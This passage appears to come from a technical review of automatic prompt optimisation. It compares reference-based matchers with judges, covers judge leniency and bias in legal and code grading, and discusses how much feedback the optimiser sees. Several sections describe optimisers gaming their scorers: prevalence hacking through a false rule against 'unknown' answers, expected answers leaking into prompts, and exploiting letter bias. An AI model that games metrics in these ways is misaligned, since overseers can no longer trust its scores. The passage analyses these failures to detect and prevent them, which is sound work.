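A program can convert "thirty days" to a number, but most free-form answers aren't so regular. Chandak and colleagues therefore tested language models as matchers. A matcher receives the question, the reference answer and the output, and checks whether the output means the same as the reference answer. A judge without a reference has to check whether the output is correct, which usually requires solving the problem.

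The table compares several ways of grading one model on hard questions from MATH, a set of competition problems whose free-form answers a rule-based program can check. It shows how well each method agreed with that program, measured by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Way of grading | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
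| Each option shown separately, to be accepted or rejected | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as a matcher with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher with the reference | 0.98 |

A very small model that had the reference answer graded far better than a model several hundred times its size that did not. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, multiple choice gave the model credit for a question it had failed in free form. The pattern was similar when people graded the answers to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. When strong judges without a reference made mistakes, they had accepted a wrong answer more than 80% of the time.

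These results hold for questions that have one correct answer and make sense without their options. Keeping only such questions removed more than half of the two datasets. Matching also doesn't suit tasks such as summarising or translation, in which many different outputs can be good. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept an executor's vague answers or several answers given at once. A prompt search might well find prompts that produce such answers if they raise the score.

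The choice of grader also affects how much harder free-form questions look. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on the same 150 news questions in both formats. Accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70.2% or 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. Correcting for random guessing lowers the multiple-choice figure to 83.6%, so guessing explains about 3 points of the 16-point gap. The rest could come from clues in the options, answers that the models recognised but couldn't recall, or graders that rejected good answers.

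*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) shows how much the grader could contribute to the gap between multiple-choice and free-form scores. In this study of video understanding, a judge rated free-form answers from 0 to 100, and those rated 80 or higher counted as correct. The gap grew steadily as this threshold rose. The reference answers were the texts of the correct options, so a model that identified the right event but described it differently could lose credit. A developer who converts multiple-choice data to free-form data this way should write several acceptable answers per question, or the optimiser may tune the prompt to match the options' wording.

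### What a prompt can gain in each format

For both multiple-choice and free-form answers, part of the gain often comes from writing answers the way the scorer expects. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* reports that GEPA raised exact match on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8% with a DeepSeek model and from 82.8% to 90.4% with a Qwen model. GEPA's prompt for the DeepSeek model included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write the letter of a multiple-choice answer in a particular form. The share of answers the scorer could parse rose from 90.4% to 94.0%, so format probably accounts for much of the DeepSeek gain. On HotpotQA, where the starting prompts already produced short answers, GEPA improved neither model.

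An optimiser can lower the score if it learns the wrong lesson about answer length. In the same study, another optimiser, SkillOpt, added an instruction to include qualifiers and attached phrases in HotpotQA answers. The answers got longer, and token F1 on the test set fell by 6.2 points.

Once the executor reliably answers multiple-choice questions with a letter, a better prompt can do little more for the answer format, but it can still improve how the executor uses the options. *UPA* (2026) prints a GPQA prompt with instructions to evaluate each possible answer, check the result against the choices and put the final letter between tags. Checking against the choices can catch arithmetic errors, but it doesn't help in a product that offers no options.

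Models may also be biased towards certain letters. To reduce this bias, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) tried 32 prompt formats, made from four instructions, two answer formats and four sets of option symbols, and chose the one with the most balanced predictions. An optimiser that uses only accuracy could increase the bias. Suppose the executor can answer 60% of the questions without guessing, and A is correct for 40% of the rest. If it had been guessing at random among four options, an instruction to choose A when unsure would raise accuracy from 70% to 76% without adding any knowledge. Reshuffling the options for every rollout removes this advantage.

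Free-form tasks seem to leave more room for rules about content, although the evidence mixes format with other differences. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* used one optimisation method on five benchmarks, with these changes in test accuracy, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Required answer | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | One of four letters | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| Hearsay (US evidence law) | Yes or no | −2.0 | +2.0 |
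| IFBench | Text that meets stated constraints | +4.8 | +23.8 |
| PUPA | A question rewritten to protect privacy | +10.5 | +26.3 |
| AIME | A whole number | not in the main comparison | −3.3 |

The large gains are all on tasks that require written text. But MMLU had less room for improvement, because accuracy started at 75% to 81%, compared with 40% to 55% on IFBench and PUPA. Every test set except MMLU's had fewer than 50 questions. AIME answers are free-form too, yet the prompt didn't help there, perhaps because instructions can teach a model to hide names more easily than to solve competition mathematics.

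An older experiment comes closer to varying only the format. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) optimised prompts for a task about working out dates, once with answer options and once with the executor writing the date. Optimisation helped little with options, where the score was probably already near its ceiling, but clearly helped without them. The two versions came from different earlier papers, so their questions may have differed. On a film-recommendation task, optimisation helped in two multiple-choice formats, with prompts that told the executor to consider factors such as genre and director. So useful domain rules can raise a multiple-choice score if the starting prompt lacks them.

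*Beyond the Answer* (2026) also found gains on multiple-choice questions. With DeepSeek-V3.2, GEPA raised accuracy on GPQA from 88.9% to 94.4% and on algebra from 91.7% to 100%. The percentages suggest about 36 questions per test, so the gains would be two and three questions respectively. None of these experiments optimised prompts for the same questions in both formats with the same optimiser, budget and feedback, so they can't isolate the effect of format.

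If the product has to produce written answers, it is safer to optimise with written answers. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) compared models trained on multiple-choice and free-form questions and found that format affected their reasoning strategies more than subject matter did. The models trained on multiple choice gave shorter, more structured responses. That result concerns training, but a prompt with instructions to eliminate options could plausibly have a similar effect on an executor.

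### How the effect of an edit depends on the task

Optimisers often add the same kinds of instructions whatever the task, such as "think step by step", "make sure to" or "be concise". Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined which of these additions were associated with higher or lower accuracy. Their main data were 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy runs on benchmarks sorted into five types of reasoning. GPT-4o rated each prompt on 12 features, and a separate program searched the inserted text for typical phrases.

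A simple comparison would be misleading, because optimisers may add certain instructions mainly when a prompt is doing badly. Gong and Wen therefore estimated how likely each edit was, given the earlier prompt's length, accuracy, model and other properties. They then gave more weight to pairs in which the edit, or its absence, was unlikely. This makes the two groups more alike in the properties that they measured. After correction for the number of tests, four associations remained:

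| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential (such as joining the last letters of words) | −6.0 |
| More encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 |
| Instructions such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |

The result for logic makes intuitive sense, because a request for brevity may stop the executor from writing out the intermediate steps it needs to track a series of coin flips. In mathematics, executors already solved 97% of the problems on average, so extra instructions had little room to raise accuracy and much more room to lower it.

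The estimates are less reliable than the table suggests. Before weighting, the effect on the two mathematics benchmarks was −27.7 points for MultiArith and only −1.9 for GSM8K. The paper lists two benchmarks in the sequential group but elsewhere describes the group as a single dataset. Gong and Wen also use word count as a rough measure of redundant material, yet longer prompts did 9.7 points better on the sequential tasks. Optimisers usually change several things at once, so "make sure to" may appear harmful only because it was added alongside a harmful example.

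Gong and Wen therefore describe these results as associations, not causal effects. They also grouped the benchmarks by type of reasoning, not by answer format, so their results don't show whether an instruction works differently in multiple choice. The results are a good enough reason to delete a suspicious instruction from an optimised prompt and rerun the validation set, but not to ban "make sure to" from every mathematics prompt.

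### A lenient and a strict judge on law exams

Long legal answers have no single correct wording, so scoring them usually requires a judge. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of judge in the optimisation loop matters. They took 2,841 open questions in German and English from LEXam, a benchmark based on Swiss law exams. They used 60 questions, one per course, as material for critiques, 240 to select prompts, and 2,541 as the held-out test set.

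The four executors were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. Each also acted as its own optimiser. The judges were Qwen3-32B, which tends to score leniently, and DeepSeek-V3, which is stricter. Both used LEXam's original judging prompt and gave scores from 0 to 1, which the paper reports as percentages.

Elganayni and colleagues used the critique-based method ProTeGi, which is designed for answers that are either right or wrong. They therefore counted an answer as a failure if it scored lower than the answer to the same question under LEXam's original prompt. They had the executor answer every question four times to reduce noise. After each of six rounds, they kept only the prompt with the highest average score on the 240 selection questions.

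They then scored every final prompt with both judges on the test set. The gains below are in percentage points over the original prompt:

| Executor | Strict judge: original score | Gain, optimised with strict judge | Gain, optimised with lenient judge | Lenient judge: original score | Gain, optimised with lenient judge | Gain, optimised with strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.27 | +3.40 | +7.17 | 51.91 | +5.45 | +2.31 |
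| Qwen3-32B | 55.78 | +2.79 | +3.50 | 60.99 | +4.20 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.92 | +4.72 | +3.92 | 64.17 | +6.51 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.61 | +5.97 | +12.06 | 63.00 | +6.74 | +5.77 |

When the same judge guided the search and scored the test, the gains ranged from 2.79 to 6.74 points. Prompts carried over better from the lenient judge to the strict one than the other way round. For Qwen3-235B, the gain was 12.06 points from lenient to strict and 5.77 from strict to lenient.

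That comparison sets gains scored by one judge against gains scored by another. For Qwen3-235B, the strict judge scored the original prompt 6.4 points lower than the lenient judge did, but scored the prompt optimised with the lenient judge only 1.1 points lower. Using the same judge to score both sides is cleaner. The prompts optimised with the lenient judge then win all four comparisons when the lenient judge scores them and three of four when the strict judge does. The exception is gpt-oss-120b, and for Qwen3-32B the difference under the strict judge is only 0.7 points.

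Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback each judge gave. The strict judge mostly objected to material that answers wrongly included, which led to narrow prohibitions. For example, one prompt includes a warning not to drift from one article of the Swiss criminal code to two others. The lenient judge mostly pointed out omissions, which led to general structures such as identifying the type of question, setting out the legal basis and then giving the analysis. They argue that a lenient judge accepts a wider range of answers, including those a strict judge scores highly, so the search can find generally useful instructions without overfitting.

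The printed prompts only partly fit this account. The strict judge's prompt for gpt-oss-120b is a general four-step procedure that covers classifying the question, rules for citations, and an answer structure of issues, legal framework, analysis and conclusion. The lenient judge's prompt for Qwen3-32B includes narrow advice, such as combining copyright and data-protection law where relevant. gpt-oss-120b is also the only executor for which the strict judge's prompt did better under the strict judge. That would fit the idea that general prompts work better, but not the idea that strict judges can't produce them.

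Two judges are too few to separate the effect of leniency from that of other differences between Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-32B might write more useful feedback. It also belongs to the same family as two of the executors and is the same model as one of them. Shared preferences within the family don't seem to be the whole explanation, since the gpt-oss models gained about as much with the Qwen judge as the Qwen models did. But such preferences could have contributed to Qwen3-235B's 12-point gain.

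Each search also ran only once, with the same random seed. The reported standard errors, about half a point, cover variation among test questions but not the chance that a second search would produce a quite different prompt. A better test would give one model lenient and strict judging instructions in turn and repeat each search with several seeds.

It is also unclear whether the answers became legally sounder. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest score gains and found the new ones more detailed and legally plausible. These were the cases most likely to look good, and the paper doesn't describe a blind comparison. All ten new answers were also longer. If both judges favour long, well-organised answers, a prompt optimised for one could also score well with the other without improving the legal reasoning. Having lawyers grade a random sample blind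 would help to settle this.

Elganayni and colleagues tried combining judges in one case, and it didn't help. With Qwen3-32B as the executor, they optimised against an ensemble that took the lowest of several judges' scores. The ensemble score rose by only 0.79 points. The resulting prompt gained 0.99 points with the lenient judge and lost 0.78 with the strict one. They attribute this to conflicting critiques. The scoring rule may also have contributed, since an improvement counts only if it raises the lowest score.

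### Judge biases and attempts to correct them

A judge's systematic errors can mislead a search, and Wahi describes several from production. The clearest is leniency towards code that looks tidy. One service allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, but a human expert gave it 1. A library contained production passwords and silently discarded errors, yet the judge gave it 4 and praised the error handling as defensive.

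A judge can also be wrong about which problems are more serious. One contract had a stray semicolon and an illegal initial term of 36 months with automatic renewal. The executor flagged the term, but the judge failed the executor for not flagging the semicolon. An optimiser given this verdict might well add a rule about punctuation.

The judge's third bias concerned wording. An executor's answer matched a human reviewer's conclusion that a revenue target didn't belong in a services agreement. The reviewer's reason was that this was the wrong type of contract for it, while the executor's was that the contractor couldn't control the result. The judge failed the executor's answer because the explanation lacked an expected phrase. The judge showed the same weakness as word-overlap metrics, even though it was a language model.

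Wahi tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its instructions. The judge rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference ratings using exact agreement and mean absolute error.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
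| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed event subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the rubric brought no gain in exact agreement. The sixth round changed only the order of the output, not the rubric's wording. A language model writes from left to right, so a judge that gives its score first can't use the explanation that follows to choose it, and the explanation may just justify the score. If the explanation comes first, the judge can use it when choosing the score.

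The change is easy enough to try in any judge prompt, but the evidence for it here is modest. The rise from 42.6% to 51.9% is from 23 directories to 28, and the gain over the starting rubric is only three directories. Wahi's reruns usually differed by one case, less than either gain, which makes pure chance less likely, but Wahi didn't measure that variation properly.

Most of the reference ratings also came from a model. Senior engineers rated 15 directories, and Wahi then tuned a strong model until its ratings were within 0.3 points of theirs on average and used it to rate the other 39. The table therefore mainly shows how closely one model agreed with another. Reading the rationale first could have moved the judge's ratings closer to the labelling model's without moving them closer to the engineers'.

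The same problem affects Wahi's warning about overfitting. A judge prompt reached 80% exact agreement on a subset of 15 directories but only 51.9% on all 54. If these were the 15 that the engineers rated, the judge matched 12 of them but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of that drop may be overfitting, as Wahi concludes, but the labels for those 39 also came from a different source. Separating the two effects would require human ratings for at least some of the 39.

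## Showing the optimiser only a score, or also the expected answer

The developer has to decide what the optimiser sees besides the score, whether a program or a judge does the scoring. The expected answer is the easiest thing to add, because the metric usually needs it anyway. It can show the optimiser what a good output looks like, but the optimiser can also copy it into the prompt.

### What right-or-wrong marks reveal

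An optimiser shown only scores sees the executor's transcripts, each marked 1 or 0. Most of what it can learn comes from comparing successes with failures. If the executor wrote "30 days" for one clause and scored 1, and wrote "sixty days" for another and scored 0, the numeral is the obvious explanation. But the clauses will differ in other ways too. If the successful one came from a lease, the optimiser might add a pointless rule about leases.

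A minibatch may also contain nothing to compare. If the executor is right on a share p of the examples, the chance that three of them include at least one success and one failure is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³

This is 72% for p = 0.6 but only 27% for p = 0.1 or p = 0.9. By default, DSPy leaves out examples with perfect scores, which makes the problem worse. With an exact-match metric, the optimiser then gets only failures, each marked 0, and has to guess what went wrong from its own knowledge of contracts and scoring programs. A developer who shows only scores should therefore include some successes.

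Scores also let the optimiser compare prompts, as in OPRO, which lists earlier prompts with their accuracies. If adding "use digits" raised accuracy from 20% to 60%, the optimiser has a reason to make the format rule stricter. But the loop has to try each change and measure it, whereas a sentence of feedback might have suggested the same change immediately.

### Directional and non-directional feedback

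*The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) calls feedback directional if it indicates which way to change something, such as a complaint that a cup of coffee is too hot. A complaint that the temperature is "not quite right" is non-directional, because it identifies what to change but not whether the next cup should be hotter or colder. A score doesn't show which property to change or in which direction.

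In 2023, researchers tested directional and non-directional feedback with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a problem where the right direction is known. The model had to find the two numbers that minimise a hidden function, and it could see its earlier guesses and the function's value at each. With directional feedback, it also received the gradient, which shows how the value changes as each number rises. With non-directional feedback, it was told only which of the two numbers to change. Each run allowed ten steps. All four functions were chosen to have their minimum away from (0, 0), because the models tended to guess that point immediately.

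When given only the values, GPT-3.5 often failed to find the minimum, while GPT-4 moved towards it step by step. With feedback, both models did better, and their final guesses were about as good as those of ordinary gradient descent with a small fixed step. Nie and colleagues also tried to make up for missing feedback by having the same model suggest, from the past guesses and values, what to change for a larger effect. This worked better than values alone but not as well as the real gradient.

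They then optimised prompts for a model that had to write poems with 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables per line. Directional feedback gave the number of syllables in a line and whether to add or remove some, while non-directional feedback gave only the number of faulty lines. The prompts improved over ten rounds, but the loop also rejected any prompt that lowered the reward, and Reflexion, the agent used for comparison, had no such safeguard. The evidence that direction itself helps therefore comes mainly from the number problem.

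An expected answer gives directional feedback on the output, because the optimiser can compare the output with it. But the optimiser edits the prompt, and many prompts would have produced "30 days", so the expected answer alone doesn't determine how to change the prompt. In the number problem, the feedback was directly about the numbers the model was choosing.

### Three revisions that fit the same failures

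Suppose the executor answered "thirty days' written notice", "thirty (30) days" and "thirty days after receipt", and the expected answer was "30 days" each time. If seven clauses in ten have a 30-day period, all three clauses in a random minibatch of three will have one about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%). The optimiser could then write a rule about the format, tell the executor to default to the most common answer, or copy the individual cases into the prompt. The table shows what an executor would answer if it followed each instruction.

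| Addition to the prompt | Clause from the minibatch | Same clause, changed to forty-five days | New clause with ninety days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rule: "Give the period as a number and a unit" | "30 days" | "45 days" | "90 days" |
| Bet: "The notice period in these contracts is 30 days" | "30 days" | "30 days" | "30 days" |
| Copied case: "In the Northgate contract, the notice period is 30 days" | "30 days" | "30 days" | "ninety days" |

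GEPA re-tests on the same minibatch, so the re-test can't distinguish the three. The validation set will expose the copied case, because that case doesn't help with other contracts. It may not expose the bet, which scores 0.7 on any set with the same mix of periods, including a held-out test set. The developer can find a bet by breaking the score down by expected answer, because the prompt will get every 30-day clause right and every other clause wrong.

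Changing one fact in a clause, as in the table's third column, distinguishes the format rule from the other two. Searching the prompt for names and answers from the examples is another check, but it produces some false alarms because a legitimate format rule may include "30 days" as an illustration. Even in a legitimate rule, an uncertain executor may repeat the illustration, so a period that never occurs in the data, such as "17 weeks", is safer.

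*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) includes a GEPA prompt with copied cases, for the task of writing Python functions from incomplete descriptions. The prompt names one function, topbottom_surfacearea, gives the value that a test expected for a radius of 5 (about 78.54), and instructs the executor to return 2πr² to match it. But 2π × 5² is about 157. The expected value is 3.1415 × 5², so the optimiser copied the answer but inferred the wrong formula from it. With this prompt, the executor solved 34.1% of the test problems, against 33.9% without optimisation. No general instruction could have done much better, because each description lacked different information.

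### Correct, wrong and missing answers

If expected answers help the optimiser by showing which way to go, wrong answers should lead it astray. Melcer and colleagues tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. Their target was the gradient analogy behind ProTeGi and TextGrad. With L for the loss, ŷ for the output and Π for the prompt, the analogy runs as follows:

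| Call to the model | Counterpart in weight training |
|---|---|
| Describe how the outputs should change | ∂L/∂ŷ |
| Describe how the prompt should change to produce such outputs | ∂L/∂Π = (∂ŷ/∂Π) × (∂L/∂ŷ) |
| Rewrite the prompt accordingly | Π − α ∂L/∂Π |

The step size, α, has no clear counterpart in text.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, filled both roles. The test questions were 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond and 120 problems each from Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic. In Web of Lies, characters make claims about each other's honesty, and the executor decides whether each of three characters is telling the truth, answering yes, no or unknown. Multistep Arithmetic uses newly invented operators. For each task, the loop had 30 examples for feedback and 50 for validation. It went through the 30 once, three at a time, so each run made ten revisions.

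In the normal condition, the feedback contained the question, the executor's answer and the correct answer. In the second condition, a wrong answer replaced the correct one. The wrong answer was the next option in the list on GPQA, a random answer on Web of Lies, and the true result plus a random whole number between −10 and 10 on Multistep Arithmetic. Each question kept the same wrong answer throughout. In the third condition, the feedback contained no expected answer, so the optimiser had to improve the prompt using only the questions and outputs.

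Melcer and colleagues ran each condition 30 times without validation, so every new prompt replaced the old one. They ran each condition only five times with validation, which used far more tokens. In these runs the optimiser wrote three candidates per revision, and the best replaced the current prompt only if it scored higher on the validation examples. They also tried a one-call version, in which the optimiser rewrote the prompt directly from the feedback, and a prompt-only version, in which it received no examples. The table gives the differences that passed a threshold corrected for the number of comparisons.

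| Comparison | GPQA | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, against correct ones | None | None | None |
| No answers, against correct ones | None | Worse without validation (p = 0.002 with one call, p < 0.0001 with three) | None |
| Wrong validation labels, against correct ones (wrong feedback in both) | None | None | Worse with three calls (p = 0.024) |
| One call, against three | None | Worse without validation (p = 0.004) | None |
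| Prompt-only rewording, against the starting prompt | None | None | None |
| Prompt-only improvement, against the starting prompt | Better | None | Better |

The last two rows differ only in the instruction to the optimiser. Asking it to reword the prompt without changing the meaning did not help, but asking for better quality and accuracy helped on two tasks, even though the optimiser saw no examples or scores. Feedback improved results further on Multistep Arithmetic, with and without validation, and on Web of Lies without validation. The three-call structure that gives the analogy its name had a clear advantage only on Web of Lies. On Multistep Arithmetic the single call may have done better, but the difference (p = 0.030) narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.025.

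The weight the empty cells deserve depends on statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. For a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), the comparison of correct with wrong answers had 79% power with the 30 runs per condition used without validation, and 12% with the five used with validation. With validation, the study would probably have found nothing even if wrong answers did great harm. The result without validation is much more informative, since 30 runs per condition were enough to detect the harm from missing answers on Web of Lies, but wrong answers could still cause a moderate loss.

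Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly writes format rules and general advice. It typically added instructions to reason step by step, not to conclude "unknown" too readily, or to keep answers short enough for the length limit. It rarely used insights from a particular question. This would explain why showing it wrong answers did so little damage. A wrong option letter still shows that the answer should be a letter, and a random Web of Lies answer usually shows that at least some characters' honesty can be determined. Without any answers, the optimiser has no sign that "unknown, unknown, unknown" is a failure.

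A longer experiment fits this account. Melcer and colleagues ran the loop for 100 revisions, ten passes through the same 30 examples, with five runs per task. Training a model's weights on so little data would normally overfit, but here accuracy on the 30 examples was about the same after ten passes as after one. The loop also didn't learn to reproduce wrong answers when the feedback consistently contained them. On GPQA, an instruction to choose the letter after the correct one would have fitted all the wrong answers, so the pattern was simple enough to put in a prompt. The optimiser may have recognised that the answers were wrong and ignored them, but Melcer and colleagues didn't test this.

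These results don't show that careless labels are safe. The wrong answers on two of the tasks were random, so no prompt could exploit them. The only significant loss from wrong labels came when they were also used to choose which prompts to keep. That test was exploratory and only just passed its significance threshold, but the result is plausible because the selection step can't disregard an implausible label. A team that can check only some of its labels should start with the validation set.

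### A judge that had to work out the answers itself

Melcer and colleagues also tried hiding the expected answers from the optimiser. A judge, which they call a critic, assessed the outputs without seeing those answers, and the optimiser saw only the judge's assessment. A separate loop used the expected answers to improve the judge's prompt. One version of the judge marked outputs right or wrong, and another scored them from 0 to 100. On Web of Lies without validation, the 0-to-100 judge led to worse prompts than direct feedback with the correct answers (p = 0.001). With validation, the 0-to-100 judge seemed to lead to better prompts, but the difference narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold.

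One of the best Web of Lies prompts came from a validated run with the 0-to-100 judge. To find out why it worked, Melcer and colleagues tested its eight sections separately and then removed them one at a time. The section that mattered contained an emphatic warning against answering "unknown", on the grounds that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". That claim is false, since in some puzzles a character's honesty can't be determined. But the executor answered "unknown" far too often, so strongly discouraging that answer raised its accuracy.

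The false claim came from the judge's feedback on a minibatch in which the executor had answered "unknown" for every character. The judge concluded that all three characters in one puzzle told the truth, although one was indeterminate. The optimiser then turned this mistake into a general rule about the puzzles. Melcer and colleagues call the result prevalence hacking, because the prompt improves accuracy on the common answers by sacrificing it on the rare one, as answering "30 days" to every clause does.

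When the optimiser saw the correct answers, it had to account for the puzzles in which "unknown" was right. It typically wrote softer advice, such as trying several approaches before giving up. This advice was more accurate, but the executor often followed it only partly and still answered "unknown". Hiding the answers led to a higher score here because the optimiser never saw the evidence against a false but useful rule. If the rare "unknown" answer matters in practice, the softer prompt may still be better.

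Validation probably helped by giving the search more chances to find such a prompt. In a follow-up on the same task, with 15 runs per validated setting, choosing among five candidates per revision beat using no validation (p = 0.0014), but checking a single candidate against its parent gave no detectable gain (p = 0.44).

### How often answers reach the prompt

Answer leakage occurs when expected answers, or hints of them, end up in the optimised prompt. Leaked answers can inflate the score on the examples they came from and mislead the executor on others. In the contract task, leakage could also put one client's terms into a prompt the company uses for another client's documents.

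In *AgentGrad*, Chu, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured leakage at several stages of a loop. Their method optimises systems of several models, each with its own prompt. When the system fails on an example, the method adds a hint, which may contain the expected answer, to one model's prompt at a time, starting with the last model. If the system then succeeds, the method uses the hinted model's new output as a pseudo-label, a stand-in for an expected answer at that step. A model compares the failed output with the pseudo-label and writes a critique. Another call groups critiques with similar remedies and writes one general critique for each group. The optimiser uses these general critiques to revise the prompt.

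A judge then searched the material from five benchmarks for content from the expected answers:

| Stage | Items with such content | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | 218 of 973 | 22.4% |
| Critiques of single examples | 112 of 973 | 11.5% |
| General critiques of several examples | 0 of 312 | 0% |
| Final prompts | 3 of 48 | 6.3% |

Some of the content in the pseudo-labels may be harmless, because a corrected final output should contain the right answer. The critiques matter more, since the optimiser is supposed to turn them into rules. The judge found no leak in 312 general critiques, so if it missed none, the true rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/312). But Chu and colleagues don't compare the judge with human readers, and a paraphrased answer is easy to overlook.

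The leaks in the final prompts must have come from another source. Chu and colleagues suspect that they came from the worked examples that their optimiser also receives, a practice they adopted from GEPA. Generalising the critiques therefore doesn't help much if the optimiser can still read the raw examples.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as a leak. One of their prompts for HotpotQA mentions the politician Dan Boren and the population of Madeira in 2011. These details clearly come from particular questions, but the prompt has placeholders where the birth date and the number would go, so it doesn't reveal the answers. Copied details like these don't explain the overall gains, since the HotpotQA prompts also raised accuracy on a different question-answering benchmark, from 24.3% to 51.2%.

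Richter and colleagues found that leakage of the reference answer grew during a search. They used GEPA to optimise guidelines meant to help people write complete requests. One model simulated a person who knows what they want. It read a guideline, an incomplete request and the reference answer, and wrote a full request. A second model, which was not shown the reference answer, then tried to solve the task. The score depended on its solution, so a guideline could score well by getting the first model to pass on the answer in its request.

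Without a constraint on the search, the requests grew more similar to the reference answers. One programming guideline called for details such as loop bounds, starting values and whether the reference code used "<" or "<=". On the school mathematics problems, one request gave away the conclusion of the reference solution. Richter and colleagues found no guidelines with an explicit instruction to copy the answer. They think the search overvalued guidelines under which the first model happened to leak it.

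### Filters, general critiques and judges without the answer

To limit copying, Richter and colleagues measured how much of the reference answer appears in the written request but not in the original one:

λ = |(R ∩ A) \ Q| / |A \ Q|

R, A and Q are the sets of six-character sequences in the new request, the reference answer and the original request, and "\" removes the sequences in the set after it. The limit for each dataset was between 0.25 and 0.45, chosen so that almost no complete, well-specified request would exceed it. The first model had up to eight attempts to stay below the limit. If all eight failed, the solver received the original incomplete request.

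The measure works better for long answers than for short ones. "30 days" contains only two six-character sequences, "30 day" and "0 days". If neither appears in the clause, a critique that includes "the answer is 30 days" has an overlap of 1, while one that includes "the answer is thirty days" has an overlap of 0, though both reveal the answer. A format rule that uses "30 days" as an example would also have an overlap of 1.

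A request can leak the conclusion of a long solution with little overlap, because the conclusion is only a small part of the text. Richter and colleagues therefore also rejected requests with phrases such as "The final answer is" or "The best option is" followed by an answer. Before any optimisation, the overlap limit alone rejected between 3.1% and 10.0% of requests, depending on the dataset. Adding the phrase check raised the rejection rate on medical questions from 6.7% to 18.0% but made no difference on programming tasks.

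The filters reduced verbatim copying, but they can't detect paraphrases or requests that narrow the possible answers. Richter and colleagues tested for these afterwards by having another model try to reconstruct the reference answer from the request. The filtered requests revealed no more than complete requests did on the mathematics and medical datasets, but they revealed more on the programming tasks. Richter and colleagues argue that the original programming task descriptions were incomplete, so any better description would also make the reference code easier to reconstruct. In one task, for example, the function had to return nothing for an empty string, which no one could have guessed from the description.

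That explanation is plausible, but the guideline they print for these tasks still includes an instruction to describe "the exact algorithm/logic" of the reference answer, and it describes the inner workings of three particular functions. Requests written with this guideline led to correct solutions for 87.6% of the test problems, compared with 77.0% for the benchmark's complete descriptions. The model that wrote the requests had access to the test problems' reference answers, so Richter and colleagues rightly treat such results as an upper bound. Even with a filter on the wording, the score still rewards passing on the solution.

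Generalising over several failures deals with the problem before the optimiser writes anything, because an answer that applies to only one of five examples doesn't belong in a general critique of all five. Chu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this doesn't reduce accuracy. When they grouped similar critiques, writing one general critique per group scored 73.9% on HotpotQA and 95.2% on PUPA, compared with 72.7% and 92.4% for joining the originals end to end. These are averages of three runs, and the difference on HotpotQA is about as large as the uncertainty. The method can still fail on skewed data, because if all the failures in a group have the expected answer "30 days", then "answer 30 days" is a valid general summary of them.

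A judge that never receives the expected answer can't pass it on. *EMO* (Xia, Tang and Deng, 2026) uses such a judge because it revises the system prompt separately for every test question, and revealing the stored answer would make the test meaningless. The judge, a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, has to solve the problem itself, score the response from 0 to 10 and write feedback without revealing or hinting at the final answer. A pattern filter rejects any revised prompt that seems to contain an answer and keeps the previous prompt. After four revisions, the method returns the response the judge scored highest.

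Revising the prompts in this way raised accuracy by about 7.6 points on average across eight executors with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The full method, which also adjusts how the executor's words are selected, raised it by 9.1 points. Much of this gain seems to depend on the strength of the judge. When Qwen3-8B judged its own responses, the gain from revising prompts fell from 7.7 points to 2.9. Choosing among several responses also helps. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B reached 60.3% with the full method, and 60.4% when the same judge picked the best of nine independent responses.

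Xia and colleagues' design guarantees that the stored answers stay out of the feedback, but a judge that has solved the problem itself can still hint at its own solution in words that a pattern filter won't recognise. If that solution is wrong, the hint is misleading, as it was in the Web of Lies puzzle.

### When to reveal the answer

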